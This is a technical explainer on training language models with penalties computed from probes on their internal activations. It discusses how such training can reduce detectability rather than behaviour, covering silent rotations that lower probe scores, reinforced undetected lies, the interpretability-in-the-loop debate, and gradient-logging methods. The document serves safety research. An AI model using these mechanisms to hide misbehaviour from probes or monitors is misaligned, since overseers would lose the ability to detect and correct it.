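# Telling apart the effects of a task loss and a penalty on a model's internal states

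## What a penalty on internal states is, and what has to be explained

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. What it computes depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. A small model has about a billion of them. The model also has layers between its input and output, and each layer produces its own list of numbers for every token in the text. These numbers are the model's activations, or internal states. A user never sees them, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them.

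Training sets the model's weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that gets larger as the model does its job worse. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

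An ordinary loss depends only on the model's outputs, while an internal-state penalty is an additional training term that depends on its activations. Such a penalty is appealing because some properties are hard to judge from outputs. For example, a lie and an honest mistake can be the same string of words. A recent case is hallucination, where a model produces fluent falsehoods. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, rewards a model based on the results of small classifiers applied to its activations.

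After training, it is hard to explain why the penalty went down, because several causes can produce the same training curve. The model may have stopped producing the bad outputs, or it may produce as many as before, but with activations that the classifier no longer detects. It is also possible that the ordinary loss caused the change and the penalty contributed almost nothing.

### Probes

Most of these penalties read the activations through a probe, a small classifier that someone fits to predict a property such as toxicity. The simplest kind is linear:

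score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the probe's weights (not the model's) with the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A logistic function then converts the score into a probability p.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, for example, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, respond to toxic online comments, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each response. They labeled a response toxic if a separate text classifier scored it 0.5 or higher. They then fitted logistic regression probes to predict these labels from the activations, using 500 samples per probe, and kept the layer where toxic and non-toxic responses separated best,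 layer 20.

They also compared ten probes fitted on different subsets of the data. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 500 samples and more than a thousand activations per layer, some of that spread is surely sampling noise. Even so, the result is a reminder that a probe finds one of many directions that correlate with toxicity in its sample. The model doesn't necessarily use that direction when it produces a toxic sentence.

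### The combined objective

The quantity that training minimises is now a sum:

L = L_task + λ·L_pen

L_task is the task loss, L_pen is the internal-state penalty, and λ is the penalty weight, which the developers choose. In the toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic samples from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. L_task was the usual next-token loss on that text, L_pen was the toxicity probability from the probe, and they chose λ = 1. Their intended use is training on an unfiltered scrape of social media, where developers want the model to learn the information without becoming more toxic.

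Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, the gradient splits too:

∇L = ∇L_task + λ·∇L_pen = g_task + g_pen

The vectors g_task and g_pen are the gradients of the two terms, with the penalty weight already included in g_pen. In plain gradient descent, a step changes the weights by −η·(g_task + g_pen), where η is a small step size. Each step is therefore the sum of a displacement from the task and a displacement from the penalty, and the two can be computed separately. This split is exact only for a single step of plain gradient descent. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient and carry over momentum from earlier steps. Over a whole run, the two terms also interact, because the task gradient at step 1,000 depends on where the penalty pushed the weights during the first 999.

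It helps to look at what g_pen contains. If the penalty is the probability p from a linear probe, its derivative with respect to the activations is

∂p/∂h = p·(1 − p)·w

A training step therefore moves the activations back along the probe's direction w, and backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer) does this by changing the earlier weights that influence h. The factor p·(1 − p) is close to zero when the probe is very confident either way, so the most blatant cases can have the least effect. More importantly, the expression contains w and h but no term for what the model writes. Any drop in toxic writing occurs because the weights that control h also control the writing.

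### Attribution, behaviour and detectability

Two questions need separate answers: which term, the task loss or the penalty, moved the weights, and whether that movement changed the model's behaviour or only the detectability of its outputs. Behaviour here means the model's outputs as judged by something other than the probe. Detectability means how well a probe separates bad outputs from good ones when both occur.

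Even a good answer to the question about the weights would not settle the question about behaviour, as a toy model shows. Suppose that whenever the model is about to write an insult, two internal numbers h₁ and h₂ go from 0 to 1. One weight, a, controls only the size of h₁. It starts at 1, and every other weight stays fixed. The probe reads only h₁, and the penalty applies whenever h₁ is above zero. The task loss depends only on whether the model's answer is correct. Insults don't affect it, so the task gradient on a is exactly zero.

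Training now drives a from 1 to 0, and the penalty causes the entire change. The insults stop if the later layers use h₁, but if those layers use h₂, the insults continue at the old rate and the probe gives every one of them a score of zero. The gradient logs of the two models would be identical on the same inputs.

The mean probe score over a model's own outputs mixes the same two things together. Let r be the fraction of outputs that are bad, and let s_bad and s_good be the average scores of the bad and the good ones. Then

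mean score = r·s_bad + (1 − r)·s_good

With some invented numbers:

| What happened | r | s_bad | s_good | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fewer bad outputs | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Bad outputs score lower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All scores shrink in proportion | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The mean falls from 0.42 to 0.18 in every case. If it falls because there are fewer bad outputs, behaviour has improved. If it falls because only the bad outputs score lower, behaviour is unchanged and the probe has become worse at distinguishing them from good ones. In the bottom row, the probe still ranks outputs in the same order from most to least suspicious. It can appear to have failed because a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.5 would now miss most of the bad outputs, but a lower threshold fixes this. Wehner and Fritz suspect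 that something like this explains part of what they saw.

The formula applies to text that the model generates, but in the fine-tuning experiment the penalty came from activations on training comments written by people. The model had no effect on the share of toxic text in those batches, so a fall in the training penalty could only mean that the activations on that text had changed. A separate measurement was needed to tell whether the model's own writing had also changed.

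It can also be unclear what happened inside a model when its behaviour improves and detectability remains. Wehner and Fritz found this when they also tried using probe scores to pick which of several responses the model should learn to prefer. They could not determine whether training had removed toxic reasoning or had left toxic representations in place behind clean outputs.

### The dispute over training on internals

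People disagree about whether anyone should use such penalties. The argument intensified in February 2026, but the basic objection is older. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two versions of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique" because developers need those techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving.

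Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set off the 2026 round by proposing to use interpretability routinely to steer training. Goodfire concedes that naive training through a probe fools the probe. It reports better results when the reward came from a probe running on a frozen copy of the model. After billions of tokens of training, that probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. To address the wider worry about testing, Goodfire suggests using cheap interpretability tools in training and different, more expensive ones for the final audit. It admits that the tools may share assumptions, which limits the audit's independence.

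In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends this research, though not necessarily the use of such training in frontier models. Nanda points out that all training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Nanda treats how much a penalty damages probes as an empirical question, and says much is still unknown, including how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient flows through it, and whether training against a frozen probe prevents someone from fitting a new one afterwards. Nanda guesses that a frozen probe is fairly safe in that last respect, and that refitting the probe every hundred steps is more dangerous because it puts pressure on whether the model can be probed at all.

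Critics in the comments replied that the point of interpretability is to serve as a held-out test. If developers train on outputs, an auditor can still check the model's written reasoning or its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad signal disappears, the activations may well have become obfuscated, and the auditor has nothing earlier in the computation left to check. One critic added that laboratories will tend to assume a useful technique causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does. Nanda answered that "held out detector" covers many different things. Linear probes might break while non-linear ones keep working, or a probe for one concept might break while probes for others keep working.

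Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, and expects the straightforward version to be "almost definitely a very bad idea" there. He defends a different design, modelled loosely on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are in separate components that learn by separate rules. The interpretability tool reads the beliefs and its output changes the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so no gradient runs back into the beliefs. Byrnes weakened the claim somewhat in a footnote added a few days later, saying that if a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't flag turns up by chance, the reward will still reinforce it.

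*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) takes a middle position. CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. The paper accepts that measures are much more useful for evaluation when they have not been used in training, and concludes that developers should decide which ones to train on and which to hold back.

Neither side denies that gradient pressure can ruin the particular probe it passes through. They disagree about how far the damage spreads to other detectors, and about what to assume before anyone has checked. The spread can be measured in a given training run, and so can Byrnes's condition about where the gradient goes. The critics' point about the burden of proof can't be settled by measurement, but it does imply that a lower penalty and outputs that look fine are a poor reason to trust a model.

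The first step is to log the gradient of each term separately during the run, since the gradients are hard to reconstruct later without saved copies of the weights and the data. The second is to relate those gradients to the applied update, the change the optimiser made to the weights, because a term with a large gradient can end up with a small share of the update. The third is to test behaviour against detectability, using a judge of outputs that is independent of the probe and probes that were not used in training. The last is to compare all of these results with control runs, which differ from the main run only in that the penalty is absent or replaced. Some of the change may well appear in the control runs too.

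## The routes by which a penalty reaches the weights

Splitting the gradient into g_task and g_pen assumes that the penalty is a term in the loss and that backpropagation runs through the probe. In reinforcement learning, developers often use the probe instead to help compute a reward for each response the model generates. Training then makes highly rewarded responses more likely, and no gradient needs to pass through the probe. In some setups, the probe only helps select training examples, so there is no penalty term to differentiate.

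### Where the score enters

In their fine-tuning experiment, Wehner and Fritz put the penalty in the loss. They froze the probe's weights, so the gradient flowed through the probe and changed only the model. With the penalty in the loss, the task gradient and the penalty gradient can each be recovered with one backward pass. They applied the probe to activations averaged over all the tokens in a training batch, so every token gets the same push along the probe's direction w, even if that token is harmless.

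In reinforcement learning, the simplest option is to subtract the probe score s, scaled by λ, from the task reward r, so that a response earns r − λs. The training code treats s as a constant, as it would a grade from a human rater. But s comes from the activations of the model being trained, so the same text can get a different score after the weights change.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model makes the penalty depend only on the text the model writes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice tasks for a second model, the solver. In mathematics and coding, they counted a task as useful if the solver got it right one, two or three times in eight attempts. Running the solver is slow (a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes), so they fitted a probe to predict usefulness from activations.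 During training, they run each new task through a frozen copy of the original task-writing model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. They reward a high probe score instead of penalizing one, but the reward reaches the weights by the same route as a penalty would. Goodfire used the same arrangement in its hallucination experiment.

Wolf and colleagues give invalid tasks a fixed negative reward and valid tasks the raw probe score. Goodfire multiplies the probe's score by a language model's ratings of legibility and substance. The first reward is a gate and the second is a product. Since neither is a sum, there is no λ and no way to say how much of a response's reward came from the probe. Someone checking such a run can still ask what would have happened with a different reward.

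Probes can also choose preference pairs. Wehner and Fritz tried this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The untrained model wrote five responses to each prompt. They labelled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred, y⁺, and the one with the highest as rejected, y⁻. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

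m = β·[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability from the untrained model, and β is a constant, which they set to 0.1. Differentiating gives

∇(−log σ(m)) = −β·σ(−m)·[∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The probe score does not appear in this expression. The probe affects training only by determining which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻, so a different judge that made the same choices would produce the same gradient. DPO therefore has no separate penalty gradient to log. One can instead compute the gradient twice at the same weights, once with the probe's pairs and once with another judge's, and take the difference. Wehner and Fritz also trained on pairs chosen by their text classifier, and those pairs would work for this comparison.

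### Two parts of the gradient

For the reward placements, the effect of treating the score as a constant follows from a short derivation. Let θ stand for the model's weights. The quantity that the developers would like to maximise is the expected penalised reward,

J(θ) = E[r(y) − λ·s(h(y))] = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − λ·s(h(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses and h(y) is the list of activations the model produces on y. The weights enter in two places. They determine how likely each response is, through π(y), and they determine the activations on that response, through h(y). By the product rule,

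∇J = Σ ∇π(y)·[r(y) − λ·s(h(y))] − λ·Σ π(y)·∇s(h(y))

Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), both sums are again averages over sampled responses:

∇J = E[(r − λs)·∇log π(y)] − λ·E[∇s]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derived the general form of this result in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. They call the first expectation the score-function part and the second the pathwise part. ("Score function" is the statistical term for ∇log π and is unrelated to the probe's score.) The score-function part changes which responses the model is likely to write. The pathwise part holds the responses fixed and changes the model's activations while it writes them.

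Treating s as a constant removes the pathwise part of the penalty gradient but keeps the part that comes from sampling, −λ·E[s·∇log π(y)]. This can be computed separately from the task gradient, E[r·∇log π(y)]. If a frozen copy of the model computes s, then s doesn't depend on θ, so the pathwise part is already zero and treating s as a constant loses nothing. In fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts, the penalty has only a pathwise part. The same is true if a developer adds the probe score to the loss on sampled responses and relies on automatic differentiation, which doesn't pass through the sampling step.

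The KL penalty, which discourages a language model from drifting away from a reference model during training, is a well-studied parallel. It is computed from output probabilities, not activations, but developers face the same choice of putting it in the reward or in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that either placement alone generally gives a biased gradient. When the responses come from the current model, using both placements gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor.

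The KL penalty is a special case when its estimate is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The pathwise part is then E[∇log π(y)], which is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Putting this estimate in the reward is therefore correct, and putting it in the loss should have no effect on average. Shah and colleagues tested the second prediction with four penalty weights on a mathematics task. Training was unstable at two of the four weights for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A term whose gradient averages to zero can evidently still disturb training, presumably because the gradient isn't zero on any particular batch.

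The pathwise part of a probe score usually does not cancel in this way, so a run that treats the score as a constant does not follow the gradient of the penalised reward. This mismatch would be a bug with a KL penalty, but developers who train with probes often want it, because the part they drop changes activations without changing the text.

### Directions that leave the outputs unchanged

The reason for dropping it is clearest for a silent direction, a direction in weight space that changes activations but not the model's outputs. The toy model with the two internal numbers h₁ and h₂ had one in the version whose later layers used only h₂. In that version, the weight a affected only what the probe read.

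Let v be a silent direction. Moving the weights along v doesn't change log π(y) for any response y, so ∇log π(y)·v = 0 for every y. The component of the score-function part along v is then

E[(r − λs)·(∇log π(y)·v)] = 0

The score-function part vanishes along v for any task reward, probe and λ. This holds for each sampled response, so it doesn't depend on the batch size or on which responses are sampled. The pathwise part has the component −λ·E[∇s·v] along v, which need not be zero. The DPO gradient, like the score-function part, contains only terms in ∇log π, so it also vanishes along v.

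The result is a special case of a more general one in *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020), which shows that if a continuous transformation of the weights leaves a loss unchanged, the gradient of that loss is perpendicular to the direction of the transformation. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) proves the converse, that if the derivative of the loss along the directions that generate a family of transformations is zero at every setting of the weights, the whole family leaves the loss unchanged. A standard example is rescaling a neuron with a ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation. The network's output stays the same, but the score of a probe that reads the neuron changes.

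Large language models have a more flexible version of this. In a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, the layers communicate through a residual stream, a running list of activations that each block reads from and adds its output to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate this whole stream without changing anything the model writes. They were looking for a way to compress models, but the proof applies equally well here. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length. Then:

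- Multiply the embedding matrix, which starts the stream, by Q.
- Multiply the output matrix of every block by Q, so that whatever the block adds to the stream is rotated as well.
- Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one, which produces the token scores, by the inverse of Q.

Each block then receives exactly what it received before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and the output matrix restores it afterwards, so Q doesn't need to be compatible with the nonlinear functions inside the blocks. RMSNorm, the common variant of the normalisation step between blocks, divides the stream by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the proof works for models that use it only after the network is rewritten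 in an equivalent RMSNorm form. An arbitrary invertible matrix can't replace Q because it would generally change the stream's length.

The rotation changes the probe's score without changing the model's words. Suppose that on some bad response the activations are 3 along the probe's direction w and 1 along a perpendicular direction u, where w and u have length one. The probe's score is 3 + b. A quarter turn in the plane of w and u takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which lowers the score to −1 + b. Even a tiny turn lowers the score, at an initial rate of 1 per radian, so the pathwise gradient along the rotation is nonzero from the start. The score-function gradient along it is zero because the model's words stay the same. A new probe fitted to the rotated model would do as well as the old probe did before the rotation, because the activations still hold the same information in a different direction.

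The weights that a real run trains determine how much of this it can exploit. Wehner and Fritz used LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices and leaves the originals fixed. If the embedding matrix has no such addition, the start of the stream can't rotate, and the complete rotation is impossible because every block only adds to the stream. Less tidy silent directions may remain, and nearly silent directions are probably more common than exactly silent ones. Kunin and colleagues also show that finite steps and weight decay can break the symmetry, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the weights stay fixed.

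### Evasion through the text

Reinforcement learning can still favour responses that the probe misses. The forum post *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, which defends some uses of probes in training, distinguishes a gradient through the probe, which acts directly on the activations, from a penalty in the reward, which only changes how strongly training reinforces each sampled response. But the post accepts that such a penalty still makes any strategy that happens not to trigger the probe more likely, and that ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward doesn't depend on activations, lacks this pressure.

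Sceptics think this concession is most of the problem. People successfully use reinforcement learning when a quantity has no usable gradient, so removing the probe's gradient should slow the search for evasions but not end it.

The length of a training run matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one response in 10,000 is a lie that earns the full task reward and that the probe misses. A run that samples 1,000 responses per step will at first draw one such lie about every ten steps. If training raises the odds of these lies by 5% per step on average, they will make up half of all responses after about 190 steps. The absence of evasion in a short run would therefore be little evidence about a run ten times as long.

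I find no way around this argument where the text itself can change.

But the argument fails when the text is held fixed. Reinforcement learning works by comparing samples, and with fixed weights, a given text produces one set of activations and therefore one probe score. The run never samples the same lie with two different internal representations, so it cannot reward the less detectable one.

Text and activations can't be fully separated, because activations depend on everything the model has written so far. A model that first writes a paragraph justifying a shortcut may have different activations when it takes the shortcut, and if the probe scores those activations lower, training will reinforce the paragraph along with the shortcut. Reinforcing some responses also changes weights that affect the activations on others. When the probe reads the model in training, its scores can therefore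 drift down without any gradient aimed at lowering them. Having the probe read a frozen copy of the model instead keeps that drift out of the reward. Wolf and colleagues likewise say that, in their own design, the model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

The model can still raise its reward by writing text that the probe overrates. When Wolf and colleagues trained against a single fixed probe, the generated tasks collapsed towards one topic. They reduced the problem by scoring each task with several probes and using the lowest score. With the smaller of two solvers, the training raised the share of useful coding tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by running the solver rather than the probe.

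A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had a worse outcome. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with half a billion weights on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a linear probe that separated correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When they used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points from one starting model and by 22 from another. The model had adopted stylistic features that correlated with correctness in the probe's training data. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact checker's verdict prevented the drop.

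They also report a change inside the model. Before this training, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 points relative to a random direction. The experiment is small (the earlier comparison used 97 test cases), so this result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the concern that a reward can change a model's internal states without a gradient through the probe.

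The derivation rules out one mechanism, a first-order push to evade the probe by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. It does not guarantee that the probe will keep working or that the behaviour will improve. The sceptics' argument shows that evasion remains possible and that more training gives it more chances to arise, but not how often it does or whether training would produce honest responses first.

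### Shares of a normalised reward

Even when the reward is a plain sum, a further complication arises from the way training code turns rewards into gradients. Most methods use an advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than others to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

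where R = r − λs is the total reward and both statistics come from the group. The gradient is roughly the average of A·∇log π(y). Since the numerator is a difference of two terms, each response's advantage splits into a task share and a penalty share over the same denominator.

For example, a group of two responses might have task rewards (1, 0) and probe scores (1, 0), with λ = 0.5. The first response solved the task and set off the probe, and the second did neither. The total rewards are (0.5, 0), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The task share is (0.5, −0.5)/0.25 = (2, −2), and the penalty share is (−0.25, 0.25)/0.25 = (−1, 1). They add up to (1, −1), so the penalty cancels half of the task share.

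Now remove the penalty. The rewards are (1, 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again (1, −1). The penalty had a share half as large as the task's, yet removing it changes nothing about the update from this group. Its presence had shrunk the denominator, which doubled the task share, and the penalty share then took the excess away. Other values of λ give the same picture until the order of the two responses flips:

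| λ | Task share | Penalty share | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 0.5 | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 0.9 | (10, −10) | (−9, 9) | (1, −1) |
| 1.1 | (10, −10) | (−11, 11) | (−1, 1) |

When λ is below 1, the penalty has no effect on this group, even if its share looks large in a log. At exactly λ = 1, the two rewards are equal and the group gives no signal. When λ is above 1, the penalty reverses the update.

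The variance of the total reward shows where this comes from:

Var(R) = Var(r) + λ²·Var(s) − 2λ·Cov(r, s)

When the task reward and the probe score rise together, the last term shrinks the denominator. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the same effect for rewards in general, where components that vary in opposite directions can push the shared denominator towards zero and turn noise into very large advantages. This is not unusual for an internal-state penalty, because developers add the penalty out of fear that the model will earn task reward through the behaviour the probe detects.

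Groups of two are an extreme case, because normalisation preserves only which response did better. With four responses, task rewards (1, 1, 0, 0), probe scores (1, 0, 0, 0) and λ = 0.5, adding the penalty changes the advantages from (1, 1, −1, −1) to about (0.30, 1.51, −0.90, −0.90). The penalty share still differs from the penalty's effect. For the first response, the share is −0.90, but adding the penalty lowers the advantage by only 0.70.

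The spread of the probe scores matters more here than their level. If every response in a group gets the same score, the penalty share is zero, however bad that score is. When choosing probes, Wolf and colleagues found that an accurate probe that gave nearly the same reward to every task from the current model provided almost no training signal, so they also measured the variance of the reward before training began.

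*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead criticises the shared denominator for destroying information. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same advantages, although a response that satisfies both criteria arguably deserves a stronger push than one that satisfies only one. The paper's advantages are ±0.71, rather than the ±1 in the example above, because it uses the sample standard deviation. For a fixed group size, this scales every advantage by the same factor. *BalCapRL* (2026) notes this in a more general proof that summing rewards before normalising discards the trade-offs between them.

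One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In the two-response example, the task share is then (0.5, −0.5), the penalty share is (−0.25, 0.25), and removing the penalty changes the advantages by exactly the penalty share. This makes attribution easier but can hurt performance. Liu and colleagues trained a model this way to call software tools, and it learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format.

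The paper's own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the weighted results. In the example, the task contributes (1, −1) and the penalty (−0.5, 0.5), for a total of (0.5, −0.5), so the penalty now halves the push from the task reward. GDPO then normalises again over the whole batch, which brings back a shared denominator, but a single group has little influence on it.

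GRPO also limits how far a response's probability can move when training code makes several updates on one set of samples. Whether the limit applies to a response depends on the sign of its total advantage. Anyone splitting the gradient after the first update therefore has to work out the limit from the total advantage and apply it to both shares, because computing it separately for each share would give two gradients that don't add up to the real one.

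## Measuring the norm and alignment of each term's gradient

When the penalty is a term in the loss, a training script can compute g_task and g_pen for any batch as follows:

1. Run the batch through the model once and compute both losses from that forward pass.
2. Backpropagate L_task alone, keep the intermediate results in memory, and copy the gradient.
3. Clear the stored gradient.
4. Backpropagate λ·L_pen alone and copy that gradient too.
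5. Now and then, backpropagate the total loss as well, and check that the two copies add up to its gradient.

Training software such as PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one, so a script that doesn't clear the task loss's gradient before computing the penalty's will record the total as the penalty's gradient. Both terms should come from a single forward pass because many models use dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. Two passes would give the terms different dropout patterns unless the script restores the random state in between. The script should copy the gradients before any clipping.

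The final check computes ‖g_total − g_task − g_pen‖/‖g_total‖, where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. This ratio should be no larger than rounding error. If it is larger, the likely causes are a missing λ, a mismatch in the random state, or averages over different numbers of tokens. The check still passes if the code accidentally treats the probe's score as a constant, because g_pen is then zero and g_total equals g_task. Confirming that g_pen isn't zero rules out this error.

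Subtracting g_task from the total gradient, which training already computes, gives the penalty gradient without another backward pass. However, the two gradients then add up to the total by construction, so their sum can't be used to check for mistakes, and rounding error can hide a small penalty gradient.

If the penalty is in the reward, one backward pass instead weights each response by the task share of its advantage, and the other weights it by the penalty share.

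Both gradients should be computed on the same examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tested this on models that predict properties of molecules. In a dataset of drug side effects where every molecule had a label for every task, the alignment of two tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured relation between the tasks. The correlation fell as the experimenters split the data so that the tasks shared fewer molecules. The same problem can arise when developers apply the penalty to a special set of prompts and the task loss to ordinary text. Computing both gradients on each set would show how much of their disagreement comes from the difference in text.

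### Cost, adapters and layers

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary step takes about three units and a step with separate gradients about five. Computing separate gradients every 50 steps adds a little over 1% to the run's computation. Memory is more of a problem, since one copy of the gradient of a billion-weight model takes 4 GB at 32-bit precision. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) also found, for image models, that memory was the main bottleneck for methods that need a gradient per task.

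Low-rank adapters such as LoRA remove most of the memory use. LoRA adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. If G is the gradient of the full matrix, then the gradient of B is G·Aᵀ and the gradient of A is Bᵀ·G. Training usually starts with B = 0, so at first A gets no gradient from either term. Doubling A and halving B leaves the model unchanged but doubles the gradient of B and halves that of A. Norms and alignments from an adapter run therefore depend on how the adapter is scaled, and it makes little sense to compare them with figures from full fine-tuning. The two terms can still be compared within one run, because both gradients use the same coordinates.

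Researchers should also log the gradients layer by layer, because a differentiated penalty doesn't reach the whole model. A probe at layer 20 can't depend on anything after that layer, so g_pen is exactly zero in the later layers. The exception is in models that use one matrix both to read in tokens and to score them at the output, where that matrix gets a penalty gradient through its first use. Checking for the expected zeros is another easy way to test the code. A penalty in the reward does reach every layer, because it acts through the probability of the whole response.

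Whole-model measurements understate both the magnitude of the cosine and the penalty's relative gradient norm in the layers the penalty reaches. Let f be the fraction of ‖g_task‖² in those layers. The cosine between the two gradients over the whole model is √f times the cosine over those layers, and the ratio of the penalty's gradient norm to the task's shrinks by the same factor. If f is 0.25, a cosine of −0.6 in those layers becomes −0.3 over the whole model.

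The simplest solution is to save three numbers per layer: ‖g_task‖², ‖g_pen‖² and the inner product g_task·g_pen. All three can be summed across layers, so anyone can later compute the norms and cosine for any part of the model. Cosines can't be summed this way, and averaging them over layers gives a small layer as much influence as a large one. The average also moves towards zero if the software reports 0 for the undefined cosine in a layer that one of the gradients doesn't reach.

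### Norm ratio, cosine, projection and conflict rate

The usual measures all follow from those three numbers.

- The norm ratio is ‖g_pen‖/‖g_task‖.
- The cosine is g_task·g_pen/(‖g_task‖·‖g_pen‖). A negative value means that the gradients conflict.
- The projection of g_pen on g_task is g_task·g_pen/‖g_task‖, the signed length of the part of g_pen that lies along g_task.
- The conflict rate is the fraction of logged steps on which the cosine is negative.

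For example, a model with two weights might have gradients g_task = (3, 0) and g_pen = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −3 and their norms are 3 and √5. The ratio of the penalty norm to the task norm is therefore about 0.75, the cosine is about −0.45, and the projection of g_pen onto the direction of g_task is −1.

To first order, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η reduces the task loss by η times the inner product of g_task with the total gradient. Without the penalty, that is 9η. With the penalty, the total gradient is (2, 2) and the reduction is 6η, so the task loss falls two-thirds as fast. In general,

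share of task progress kept = 1 + (norm ratio × cosine)

Combining the two terms slows the penalty's decrease more here. A step on the penalty alone would lower it by 5η, but the combined step lowers it by 2η, or 40% as much. A step on the task loss alone would raise the penalty by 3η.

Changing λ changes the norm ratio in proportion but does not affect the cosine. In the example, doubling λ cuts task progress to 3η, tripling it cuts progress to zero, and anything higher makes the task loss rise. The gradients logged at one step are therefore enough to calculate the effect of any λ on that step, but not over a whole run. These figures assume plain gradient descent and may not hold for Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient before applying it.

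### Sampling noise

The gradient of a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. This noise can be very misleading about whether the task and the penalty conflict over the data as a whole, but it doesn't matter for explaining what happened on a particular step, because the noisy gradient is the one that moved the weights.

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or about 0.0003 for ten million trainable weights. This formula assumes that noise is spread evenly over all directions. Gradient noise is usually concentrated in far fewer directions, so unrelated gradients can have much larger cosines. A better baseline is to replace the probe's direction with a random one of the same length and measure the cosines again at the same weights and on the same batch.

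Noise also inflates norms. Let G be the gradient of one term over all the data, and let N be the average squared length of the noise in a batch. The batch gradient then has an average squared norm of ‖G‖² + N. If the noise in the two terms is independent, their inner product is still right on average, so the inflated norms pull the cosine towards zero:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(q_task·q_pen), where q = ‖G‖²/(‖G‖² + N)

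If noise makes up nine-tenths of each squared norm, a true cosine of −0.45 is measured as about −0.045. The norm ratio is also distorted unless noise makes up the same share of both squared norms.

The noise in the two gradients is often not independent, because one unusual text can produce a large gradient in both terms. This also shifts the inner product, either up or down.

The remedy is to split the batch at random into halves A and B, compute both gradients on each half, and multiply only across halves:

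‖G_task‖² ≈ g_task,A · g_task,B

G_task·G_pen ≈ ½·(g_task,A · g_pen,B + g_task,B · g_pen,A)

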